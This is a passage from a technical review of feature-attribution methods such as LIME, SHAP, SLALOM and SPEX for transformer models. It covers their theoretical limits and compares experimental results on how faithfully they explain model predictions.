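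All these comparisons depend on a few standard datasets, and *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that small gains on them may not reflect better forecasting in practice. The comparisons also measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether a transformer that matches a linear model has learned the same weighted sum or something quite different. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) notes that FITS, a linear model with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters, matches PatchTST, a strong transformer. It also notes that earlier work had not looked inside the transformers to explain why linear models perform comparably.

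## What does non-additivity mean for LIME, SHAP and similar methods?

LIME and SHAP give each token a score for any model, additive or not. If the model is additive, the scores are the terms of its sum, so deleting a token with a score of 2 lowers the output by 2. If the model averages, the scores can still be useful, but they can't be read as the amount the output would drop if a token were deleted.

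### Fitting a simple model near one input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common attribution methods all solve the same kind of problem. Each one looks for the simple model $g$ that best matches the complex model $f$ on altered versions of a single input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

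Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of simple models, which are linear for all eight methods. The random alteration $\xi$ comes from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, called the neighbourhood, and the loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The methods differ only in their neighbourhood and loss. The table lists six of the methods.

| Method | How it alters the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
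| Gradient | tiny random changes | the gradient |
| Gradient × input | scales it by a factor just below 1 | the gradient |
| Integrated gradients | scales it by a random factor between 0 and 1 | the gradient |
| Leave-one-out | removes one feature at a time | the output |
| LIME | removes random subsets, with more weight on small removals | the output |
| KernelSHAP | removes random subsets, weighted to give Shapley values | the output |

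The choice of neighbourhood can reverse the sign of a score. The two-token head from the start returns 1.2 for the full text, 1 for A alone and 2 for B alone, and we again set its output for the empty text to 0. If we fit a linear model to the full text and the two single deletions, A scores −0.8 and B scores 0.2. If we fit it to all four inputs with equal weight, A scores 0.1 and B scores 1.1. The first fit matches its three inputs exactly but predicts 1.8 for the empty text. The second is off by 0.45 on every input, and no linear model has a smaller maximum error on these four.

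Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest maximum error that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs. However well a simple model in $\mathcal{G}$ fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least $\varepsilon$. So we have to choose a neighbourhood before we can ask which explanation is best. This also helps explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

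A local fit doesn't need the model to be additive everywhere, so the impossibility proof alone doesn't tell us how large the error will be. For a single softmax head, we can calculate it. If we remove a set of tokens $S$ whose attention weights sum to $\alpha_S$, the output falls by

$$F - F_{\setminus S} = \frac{1}{1-\alpha_S}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_j\,(v_j - F)$$

Only the factor in front of the sum on the right is non-additive. Removing 10 of 200 equally weighted tokens makes this factor 1.05, so additive scores can be almost exact. Removing half of them makes it 2. Softmax's non-additivity therefore matters little for small edits to long texts, but a lot for the large deletions that LIME and SHAP also sample. Deeper models add other interactions, which this formula leaves out.

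Leemann and colleagues measured fidelity on real reviews by removing up to ten random tokens and comparing the predicted change in output with the actual change. LIME, SHAP and LRP had similar errors, all much larger than those of SLALOM, their softmax-based surrogate. They suggest that linear surrogates may be unable to do better. But they fitted this version of SLALOM to texts with at most five tokens removed, whereas LIME and SHAP normally sample much larger deletions, so part of the gap may come from this difference in deletion size.

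LIME users can check its fidelity for a particular text by testing the fitted model on deletions it was not fitted to. Han and colleagues recommend holding out some deletions for this test and know of no LIME software that does so.

### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values have a close link to additive models. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start by writing a function as a sum of terms, some for single features and others for interactions between several. The Shapley values are then linear combinations of these terms. For the two-token head, with $z_A$ and $z_B$ equal to 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent, the decomposition is

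$$f(z) = z_A + 2z_B - 1.8\,z_A z_B$$

SHAP divides the interaction equally, which gives the same Shapley values as before: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for A and 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 for B. The attention weights were 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The SHAP scores correctly sum to 1.2, but they don't show that each token contributes much more alone than with the other present.

If the model has no interactions to divide among tokens, each token's Shapley value is its own term, so SHAP recovers the additive model exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg also define a decomposition for every choice of what an absent feature means. For example, if we set the output for the empty text to 1.8, the head becomes $1.8 - 0.8z_A + 0.2z_B$, which has no interaction. With two tokens, we can always find an empty-text output that removes the interaction, but with three or more we usually can't, because one number would have to remove several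 interactions.

A text made of copies of one word is an extreme case. Suppose a model returns $c$ for any number of copies and 0 for none. With three copies, the decomposition has a term of $c$ for each copy, $-c$ for each of the three pairs and $c$ for all three together. Each copy gets

$$c - \frac{c}{2} - \frac{c}{2} + \frac{c}{3} = \frac{c}{3}$$

The interactions are as large as the terms for single tokens, but the scores look like those of a model that adds $c/3$ per copy. Bordt and von Luxburg's $n$-Shapley values would distinguish the two models, because they include separate terms for interactions between up to $n$ features.

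### Recovering a known weight

Leemann and colleagues tested whether SHAP can recover the weights of the synthetic linear dataset from the trained models. They gave the models texts that repeated "perfect", whose true weight is 1.5, and used KernelSHAP to explain the outputs. For a fully connected network with 400 hidden units, each copy of the word scored about 1.5 at every text length. For BERT and GPT-2, the scores were too high for short texts and too low for long ones.

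This follows from the nearly constant outputs of these two models. SHAP scores must sum to the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty text. If this difference is $c$ for every text, the average score of $k$ copies is $c/k$. For example, if $c = 6$, the average score is 6 for one copy, 1.5 for four copies, which is correct, and 0.6 for ten copies. Position vectors can make the copies' scores differ, but they can't change the average.

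The error comes from the transformer, since SHAP divides the model's actual output, but the explanation still misleads someone who wants to learn about the data. Leemann and colleagues are concerned about scientific uses such as drug discovery, where researchers read an explanation as evidence about the world. In this experiment, such researchers would wrongly conclude that "perfect" counts for less in the data the more often it occurs.

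The scores also don't predict what the model does after a deletion. Removing one of ten copies hardly changes the output, although the copy has a score of $c/10$. No single score per copy can predict both this effect and, when summed, the effect of removing all ten. Leave-one-out scores, for example, would correctly be zero for removing one copy, but their sum would wrongly imply that removing all ten has no effect.

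These texts are unlike anything the models saw in training, so the experiment shows how recovery can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. The true weights for real film reviews are unknown, so Leemann and colleagues compared the scores with those of a Naïve Bayes model, which weights each word by how often it occurs in positive and negative reviews. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62 for SHAP and between −0.22 and 0.03 for plain gradients. SHAP therefore recovers some of the Naïve Bayes word ranking, although it may be correct for a transformer to rank words differently.

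### Predicting a change and ranking the tokens

Many people use attribution scores only to find the most important words, which doesn't require the sizes of the scores to be right. Take six tokens with equal attention and values of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so that the head returns 1. Their leave-one-out scores are 0.4, 0.2, 0, and −0.2 for each of the last three. The first three scores add up to a predicted drop of 0.6, but removing those tokens together lowers the output from 1 to 0. The top three tokens are still the right ones to pick, because removing any other three would lower the output less.

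Deletion tests measure only how an explanation ranks tokens, since multiplying all its scores by ten would give the same result. Leemann and colleagues removed tokens from the highest score down and averaged the drop in the target class's score, so a larger average drop is better. They used two-layer models for the IMDB film reviews and six-layer models for the Yelp restaurant reviews.

| Method | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, DistilBERT | IMDB, GPT-2 | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, DistilBERT | Yelp, GPT-2 |
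|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.849 |
| LRP | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.479 | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 0.292 |
| Gradient | 0.069 | 0.131 | 0.269 | 0.281 | 0.243 | 0.290 |

SHAP had the best average on both datasets, 0.868 on IMDB and 0.854 on Yelp. Rankings derived from SLALOM did slightly better than SHAP in three of the six columns, but their best averages were 0.866 and 0.801. So additive scores can rank tokens very well for models that are not additive. SHAP and integrated gradients both give scores that add up to a difference in output, yet integrated gradients placed near the bottom of the table. Additivity can't explain that gap, or LIME's poor results on GPT-2.

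SHAP's good ranking comes with a longer running time. With 5,000 samples, it took 11.6 seconds to explain one prediction of a six-layer BERT, compared with 3.9 seconds for LIME and 0.02 seconds for LRP.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, got less encouraging results for features inside a transformer. They extracted features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a few active features out of many. They trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features and explained it with SHAP. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

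The rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of this change was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. For the network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient × input agreed better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is faithful.

With signs included, the correlations for SHAP were −0.05 and −0.16, neither significant. These correlations are weak evidence about SHAP because of how the scores were calculated. For the linear classifier, the score was the feature's weight times its average deviation from a background mean. Both averages came from random samples of the same dataset, so the deviations almost cancel and the sign of the score is largely sampling error. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem, and their signed correlations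 were positive but small, at 0.09 to 0.14 among active features. Even these correlations may understate SHAP's faithfulness, because SHAP explained the classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features that changed from the others fairly well (an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

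### Deleting a token or replacing it

The impossibility proof compares texts of different lengths, and deleting tokens creates such texts. Replacing a token keeps the length fixed, and a head with uniform attention can compute an exact sum for inputs of fixed length. Replacement may therefore make additive scores accurate, depending on how much attention the replacement token receives.

Take $k$ copies of "perfect" in a single head that returns $c$ for them, and replace some with a neutral token of value 0. If the neutral token gets $\rho$ times the attention of "perfect" and $m$ copies remain, the output is

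$$\frac{m\,c}{m + \rho\,(k-m)}$$

With $\rho$ = 1, this is $cm/k$, so every replacement lowers the output by $c/k$ and the model looks additive. With $\rho$ = 0.1 and four copies, the output is 0.97$c$, 0.91$c$ and 0.77$c$ after one, two and three replacements, then 0 after the fourth. This is close to deletion, where the output stays at $c$ until the last copy is removed. Replacing copies with a placeholder that the model has learned to ignore therefore has much the same effect as deleting them, even though the text keeps its length.

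SHAP gives each copy $c/4$ in all three cases. This score correctly predicts the effect of changing one copy only when $\rho = 1$. Replacement also can't fix the recovery failure, because $c/4$ equals the true weight of 1.5 only if $c = 6$.

Sarpong and Commey describe three standard ways to define the output when some features are absent:

- The single-reference value puts a fixed baseline in their place, such as a mask token.
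- The marginal value averages over replacements from other examples, without regard to the features still present.
- The conditional value averages over examples that match the features still present.

All three put something in the removed token's place. Another option is to delete the token and shorten the sequence. The marginal and conditional values are the same if the features are independent, but words in a sentence are not independent. After "New", a conditional replacement for "York" would often be "Zealand" or "Jersey", while a marginal replacement could be any word.

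### A transformer trained with missing inputs

Most models aren't trained on incomplete inputs, so their outputs for these may be arbitrary. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* that sampling calendar features independently can produce a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon. Their model, SHAPformer, is trained to forecast from incomplete inputs instead.

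SHAPformer predicts the next week of an hourly series, such as electricity demand, from the previous week and other variables such as temperature. It removes an input by setting that input's attention score to minus infinity before softmax. Softmax then distributes the attention among the remaining inputs, as it did when we deleted a token from the two-token head. During training, each of the seven past days and each of the other variables has a 50 per cent chance of being removed.

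Grouping the inputs this way leaves only 13 or 14 features, so Hertel and colleagues can run the model on every subset (8,192 for 13 features) and calculate exact Shapley values for the groups. They compared these values with those from three approximate SHAP methods applied to an ordinary transformer. WindowSHAP uses the same groups, while the other two methods treat every value at every hour as a feature. The errors in the table come from synthetic data with known SHAP values.

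| Method | Seconds per explanation, synthetic data | Seconds per explanation, electricity demand | Error in overall importance (percentage points) | Error in single explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 21.9 | 0.6 | 1.64 | 0.016 |
| WindowSHAP | 7.8 | 3.5 | 5.41 | 0.049 |
| PermutationSHAP | 1,124 | 484 | 7.98 | 0.056 |
| KernelSHAP | 252 | 137 | 11.09 | 0.063 |

SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1 per cent higher than the ordinary transformer's on the synthetic data and on electricity demand, and 8 per cent lower on electricity prices. It took between two and thirteen times as long to train.

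The error comparison somewhat favours SHAPformer. Hertel and colleagues calculated the correct SHAP values from the process that generated the data, resampling absent inputs conditional on those still present. A model trained to forecast from any subset of inputs learns something close to this conditional value, whereas the other methods sample absent inputs more independently. The other methods also explain a different model, which may have learned to rely on different inputs. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be true to that model and still differ from the SHAP values they calculated.

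SHAPformer makes the outputs for incomplete inputs meaningful, but it doesn't make the model additive. In the synthetic data, weekends and holidays shrink the daily pattern, and a method that gives each feature one score still has to divide such interactions among the features. The number of subsets also doubles with each added feature, so running the model on every subset of a 30-token text would take over a billion runs.

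### A limit that doesn't depend on softmax

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that SHAP can be unreliable even for models without attention, although the fully connected network recovered the weight of "perfect". The paper's theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

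The problem arises even with a single feature. Let the baseline be $x$ = 0 and the input $x$ = 2. The first model returns $x$. The second rises from 0 to 4 at $x$ = 1 and then falls to 2 at $x$ = 2. Completeness gives the feature a score of 2 in both models, but a small increase in $x$ raises the first output and lowers the second. In a third model, which rises from 0 to 2 at $x$ = 1 and returns to 0 at $x$ = 2, the feature's score is zero, although the output is changing steeply at the input. Linearity extends the examples to many features, since adding the same functions of other features to each model doesn't change this feature's score.

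Suppose a user applies a rule to the scores to decide whether the output is falling. The first two models have the same scores, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both. The user is therefore right about the second model with probability $p$ and about the first with probability $1-p$. This means the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for falling and rising models sum to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

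Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any class of models that contains enough piecewise linear functions, as reasonably large neural networks do. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem limits what users can infer from such scores. This differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

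Besides the worst case, which might be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures on average over random polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. The plain gradient was often more reliable for small changes to an input, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. They quote a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid without further assumptions.

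The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values, such as embeddings, and not directly to whether a token is present or absent. The two-token head shows that the same problem arises when tokens are deleted. An additive model with weights of 0.1 for A and 1.1 for B has the same Shapley values as the head, but deleting A lowers the additive model's output by 0.1 and raises the head's by 0.8.

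*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that local explanations reveal nothing definite about a model unless we assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for nearby inputs. Testing a surrogate on new deletions, as suggested above for LIME, is one way to get evidence for such an assumption.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, for any type of model, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If two words nearly always occur together, equally accurate models can rely on either, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other. So although SHAP's good deletion scores show that it ranks the words well for one trained model, retraining could change the order.

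To answer a specific question about a model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it on altered inputs. To find out whether the model would still classify a review as positive without "superb", we can delete the word and look at the output. If two words may be redundant, we can delete both. This takes a few runs, compared with the 5,000 samples that Leemann and colleagues used for each SHAP explanation. It also works whether the model adds or averages.

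## Can a surrogate built on softmax explain transformers better?

Each run of a model on an altered input tests only one alteration, whereas a surrogate can predict the results of many at once. If transformers tend to average, a surrogate that also averages might predict their outputs better than one that sums. Leemann and colleagues designed SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model, for this purpose.

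### Two scores per token

SLALOM gives each token $t$ a value score $v(t)$ and an importance score $s(t)$. Its output for a text is an average of the value scores, with softmax weights that it computes from the importance scores:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

A token's value score is the log odds for a text that consists of that token alone. Its importance score sets how much weight it gets when it appears with other tokens. Adding the same number to every importance score doesn't change the weights, so Leemann and colleagues fix the sum of the importance scores, for example at zero. With more than two classes, a token has one value score per class but still only one importance score.

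The two-token head is a SLALOM with $v(A)$ = 1, $v(B)$ = 2 and $s(A) - s(B) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. A real attention head is more flexible, because its weights also depend on which token is attending.

In Leemann and colleagues' explanation of one film review, "the" has a positive value score but a very low importance score. The model would treat the word as positive on its own, but almost any other word outweighs it. An explanation that gives each token only one number can't separate value from importance.

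SLALOM's output always lies between the lowest and the highest value score in the text. Ten copies of "perfect" therefore get the same output as one, and the trained transformers behaved the same way. For the same reason, SLALOM can't describe a model that becomes more confident as similar evidence accumulates. Leemann and colleagues accept that it is a poor choice for explaining a model that has learned a linear relation.

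### Can transformers represent and learn it?

Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can represent any SLALOM if its embeddings and heads have at least three coordinates. The first two coordinates of each embedding hold the token's importance $s(t)$ and its value $v(t)$, and the third is zero. The query is the same for every token and selects $s$ from the key, so the score before softmax is the importance of the attended token. The value vector carries $v$ in its third coordinate, so the head outputs the weighted average of $v$ there. Because the embedding is zero in that coordinate, the skip connection doesn't change the average, and the classification head can read it directly.

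The printed proof swaps the query and key matrices, which would give every token equal weight, but swapping them back fixes the proof. The construction leaves out layer normalisation, but it doesn't need the division or the growing magnification that a sum requires.

To test whether training finds such a solution, Leemann and colleagues generated texts of up to 30 words from a vocabulary of up to 200, with labels that follow a known SLALOM. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 with between one and 12 layers, then fitted SLALOM to each trained model. The mean squared error between the true and recovered log odds was below 0.0002 in every case, and the error for the scores themselves was at most 0.017. Deeper models did about as well as shallow ones. These models were trained on 16 times as many examples as those trained on linear data, so the form of the relation is not the only reason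 the two experiments' results differ.

### Recovering the scores from a few outputs

If a model is a SLALOM whose output is not constant, we can find all its scores for a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens from $2|V|-1$ outputs. Running each token alone gives the $|V|$ value scores. Then we pair each token $\tau$ with a reference token $\theta$ that has a different value score. The weight on $\tau$ in the pair is

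$$g = \frac{F(\tau,\theta) - F(\theta)}{F(\tau) - F(\theta)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s(\tau) - s(\theta) = \log\frac{g}{1-g}$$

This takes $|V|-1$ more outputs, and the fixed sum of the importance scores does the rest.

BERT outputs 2.5 for "perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect", which is enough to calculate the surrogate's weights for these two words. The weight on "perfect" is 2.6/5.1, about 0.51, and its importance score is higher than that of "worst" by log(2.6/2.5), about 0.04. The outputs are rounded to one decimal place, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative.

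The paper prints the difference as $\log(1/g - 1)$, which has the wrong sign. In the two-token head, $g$ is 0.8 for A, so the printed formula would make B the more important token. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, because the fitting routines don't use the formula.

Leemann and colleagues don't use this minimal method in practice because it is numerically unstable. If two tokens have value scores of 1.0 and 1.1, an error of 0.05 in the output for the pair changes the estimated weight by 0.5. The method also assumes the model is exactly a SLALOM, so with a real transformer, different reference tokens can lead to different importance scores.

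### Two ways to fit it

The faster routine, SLALOM-eff, runs the model on random pairs of tokens from the text, which takes little compute because each input has only two tokens. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent to reduce the squared error.

The other routine, SLALOM-fidel, deletes up to five random tokens from the full text, then alternates between fitting the value scores and the importance scores. When the importance scores are fixed, the output is linear in the value scores, so ordinary least squares finds the best ones. The routine then fixes those value scores and solves a second least-squares problem to get new importance scores.

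SLALOM-eff measures how words act in pairs, without their context, whereas SLALOM-fidel measures how they act within a particular review. The same word can therefore have different scores under the two routines.

### Predicting outputs and ranking words

When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten tokens from real reviews, SLALOM-fidel predicted the change in output with up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next best method, LRP. This is the strongest result in SLALOM's favour, but softmax may not be the main reason for it. An additive model can also be almost exact for small deletions from a long text, so softmax can make a large difference only if a few tokens hold much of the weight. A linear surrogate fitted to the same small deletions would show how much softmax contributes.

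The table compares the methods on other measures, averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The models, deletion test and timing set-up are the same as in the earlier comparison of SHAP with other methods. Naïve Bayes again stands in for the unknown true weights. AUROC measures agreement with annotators. SLALOM's two scores are combined into one here.

| Method | Correlation with Naïve Bayes, IMDB | Agreement with annotators, Yelp | Deletion score, IMDB | Deletion score, Yelp | Seconds |
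|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM-eff | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.0 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.51 | – | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.8 |
| SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.6 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.9 |
| LRP | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |

SLALOM-eff is faster than SHAP and LIME and agrees better with Naïve Bayes. LRP does about as well as SLALOM-eff on all four quality measures in a hundredth of the time, but it needs access to the model's internals.

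SLALOM-fidel best predicts the effect of small deletions, but it ranks words by importance poorly on Yelp. With BERT, its deletion score was 0.667, compared with 0.863 for SLALOM-eff. This is probably because deleting the top-ranked words soon produces texts very different from those SLALOM-fidel was fitted to.

The importance scores add little to these rankings. Ranking by the value score alone gives SLALOM-eff deletion scores of 0.851 and 0.801, almost the same as using both scores. Importance scores predicted the annotators' choices slightly better than the size of the value scores for BERT (0.807 against 0.786) and GPT-2 (0.685 against 0.674), but not for DistilBERT (0.681 against 0.688). Leemann and colleagues conclude that the two scores serve different purposes, though how the scores are defined supports this better than these small differences do.

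A good deletion score also doesn't show that the explained model averages over tokens. Leemann and colleagues used SLALOM-eff to explain a fully connected network that reads weighted word counts and has no attention. SLALOM-eff scored 0.960, ahead of LIME (0.948) and SHAP (0.802).

Leemann and colleagues also tested how well SLALOM's scores agree with human annotators on two larger models fine-tuned on Yelp. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.740 for BLOOM, a 7.1-billion-parameter transformer. For Mamba, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model without attention, it reached 0.535, and the importance scores alone reached 0.437, which is worse than chance. They therefore recommend SLALOM only for models known to have attention-like behaviour. Agreement with people measures plausibility, so the BLOOM result doesn't show that SLALOM predicts a large model's outputs accurately. With 1,000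 samples on BLOOM, SLALOM-eff took 0.6 seconds, compared with 15.7 for LIME and 25.0 for SHAP.

Such a surrogate can be used to look for flaws in a classifier. Leemann and colleagues listed the high-importance words from 15 film reviews and found that BERT treated "somehow", "probably", "maybe" and even "surprised" as strongly negative. Four small edits, which included adding some of these words, changed a review's predicted class from positive to negative without really changing what the review said.

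### The combined score

To rank tokens, Leemann and colleagues turn the two scores into one by asking what happens when a token fades out of the text. They multiply each token's $\exp(s)$ by a factor $\lambda_i$, which is 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. The derivative of the output with all tokens present is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \lambda_i} = \alpha_i\,\bigl(v(t_i) - F\bigr)$$

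They then drop $F$, on the grounds that it is the same for every token, and rank the tokens by $v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$, which they call the linearised SLALOM score. But the derivative multiplies $F$ by $\alpha_i$, which differs between tokens, so dropping $F$ can change both the order of the tokens and the signs of their scores.

In the two-token head, the derivatives are 0.8 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.16 for A and 0.2 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.16 for B. Like the leave-one-out scores, they are negative for A, which lowers the output, and positive for B, which raises it. With $s(A) = \ln 4$ and $s(B) = 0$, the linearised scores are 4 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first and both tokens appear to contribute positively. Dividing these scores by the softmax total of 5 gives 0.8 and 0.4, the same as CP-LRP, which also does not account for how attention shifts when a token is removed.

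The linearised score is still useful for a different purpose. The softmax total is always positive, so SLALOM's output has the same sign as

$$\sum_i v(t_i)\exp(s(t_i))$$

This is an additive model, and it predicts the same class as SLALOM for every text. Removing the tokens with the largest linearised scores flips a positive prediction with the fewest deletions. To predict how much the log odds change when one token is removed, we need the derivative or, better, the full SLALOM formula. The rankings by linearised score and by derivative differ most when the log odds $F$ are far from zero, because the linearised scores omit the term $\alpha_i F$.

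### What two scores per token can't express

SLALOM gives a word the same two scores wherever it occurs in a text. It therefore predicts the same output for "worst perfect" and "perfect worst", and it has no scores for phrases. Words interact only by reducing each other's weight in the average.

The double negative in "Her acting never fails to impress", an example from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), shows why this matters. Suppose a classifier gives the sentence log odds of +2. Masking either "never" or "fails" changes them to −2, but masking both returns them to +2. These numbers are made up, but Kang and colleagues report that masking "never" did turn their model's output negative.

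No SLALOM can match these outputs. The sign of its output depends on a sum, to which the rest of the sentence contributes some positive amount $r$. "Never" and "fails" must each contribute less than $-r$, because each turns the output negative when the other is absent. With both words present, the sum is even more negative, but the classifier's output for the full sentence is positive.

SHAP doesn't reveal the double negative either. Each word lowers the output by 4 if it is added first and raises it by 4 if it is added second, so both get a score of zero. A reader would conclude that neither word matters, although masking either one changes the predicted class.

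### Estimating interactions directly

Kang and colleagues propose a surrogate, also called SPEX, that can have a separate term for any group of tokens. The output is a sum of these terms, and a term changes sign each time we mask one of its tokens:

$$f(M) = \sum_T (-1)^{|M \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here $M$ is the set of masked tokens, and $F(T)$ is the size of the term for the group $T$. This is a Fourier transform for inputs that are either present or absent. The double negative needs only one term, with $T$ = {never, fails} and $F(T)$ = 2.

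The terms are hard to find because a text of 1,000 words has about half a million pairs of words and 166 million groups of three. SPEX assumes that only a few terms are large and uses masks designed so that the outputs reveal which ones.

A limited set of masks can't separate all the terms, so the terms add together in groups. If a group contains only one large term, planned changes to the masks either flip the sign of the group's total or leave it the same, depending on which tokens are in that term. Kang and colleagues take these changes from an error-correcting code, a method for sending messages over noisy channels, so the pattern of signs identifies the tokens even if a few signs are wrong. SPEX subtracts each term it finds and repeats the search.

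Kang and colleagues tested the softmax surrogate on film reviews with DistilBERT, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They masked whole sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP, whose questions require counting, adding or sorting. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that a surrogate predicts, over random masks that hide about half the input. "All pairs" is a surrogate with a term for every token and every pair of tokens, which was practical only for shorter inputs.

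| Input | Linear (LIME) | All pairs | SPEX | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
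| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.46 | – | 0.55 | 36 |

On film reviews, a linear surrogate explains about 60 per cent of the variance even with half the words masked. It does worse on the questions, where the answer often depends on several sentences or words together. Pairs of words account for most of the gap between the linear surrogate and SPEX on the two shorter word-level inputs, but larger groups also matter on short HotpotQA inputs.

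SHAP's $R^2$ was below zero for most of the longer inputs, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average output. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values are designed to sum to the output on the full input, not to predict outputs under random masks.

For reviews of more than about 128 words, SPEX predicted the outputs better than a linear model with one weight per word, while using fewer terms. But both the number of terms and $R^2$ fall as texts get longer, so SPEX probably misses more terms in long texts. We therefore can't take the number of terms as the number of interactions that matter.

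These results also bear on SLALOM, although Kang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. In a softmax average, every token interacts with every other. If about 100 terms predict 76 per cent of the variance for a review of several hundred words, interactions between particular words probably matter more than general competition for attention. But the researchers replaced masked words with a token for unknown words, which can take over the missing word's attention. Deleting the words might have produced more competition.

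SPEX needs about 16,000 runs of the model for the shortest inputs and 43,000 for the longest. It can also fail if the outputs depend on many small interactions instead of a few large ones.

### Large interactions usually contain smaller ones

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number of runs about tenfold by using a further regularity. If a group of tokens has a large term, the groups formed by removing one of its tokens usually do too. They measured this on 20 examples each from film reviews and image captioning. For the largest terms, on average more than 80 per cent of these smaller groups also had terms among the largest.

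The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. A decision tree can be rewritten exactly as a sum of Fourier terms, and keeping the largest 200 or so preserves nearly all the accuracy. Across four datasets, the resulting surrogate was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear surrogate fitted with LASSO.

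The double negative described above is a hard case for this method. The output averages zero over the two states of "fails" whether or not we mask "never", so a tree that splits on one word at a time does not improve its fit by splitting on either word alone. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do badly when large interactions contain no smaller ones. The 80 per cent figure suggests that such cases are uncommon in practice, presumably because words like "fails" also affect the output on their own.

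Both papers acknowledge that a list of 200 interactions is harder to read than one or two scores per word. Kang and colleagues illustrate what the interactions can add with a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The last sentence of the prompt warns that pulling the lever may cause strain, which should make it even clearer that there is no reason to pull it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly in only 11.8 per cent of 1,000 trials. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found an interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". SHAP gave negative scores to "pulling" and "lever" but positive scores to the surrounding words. When Kang and colleagues removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 per cent. This is only weak evidence for the value of the interactions, because it comes from a single prompt and SPEX's scores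 for single words already pointed to the sentence.

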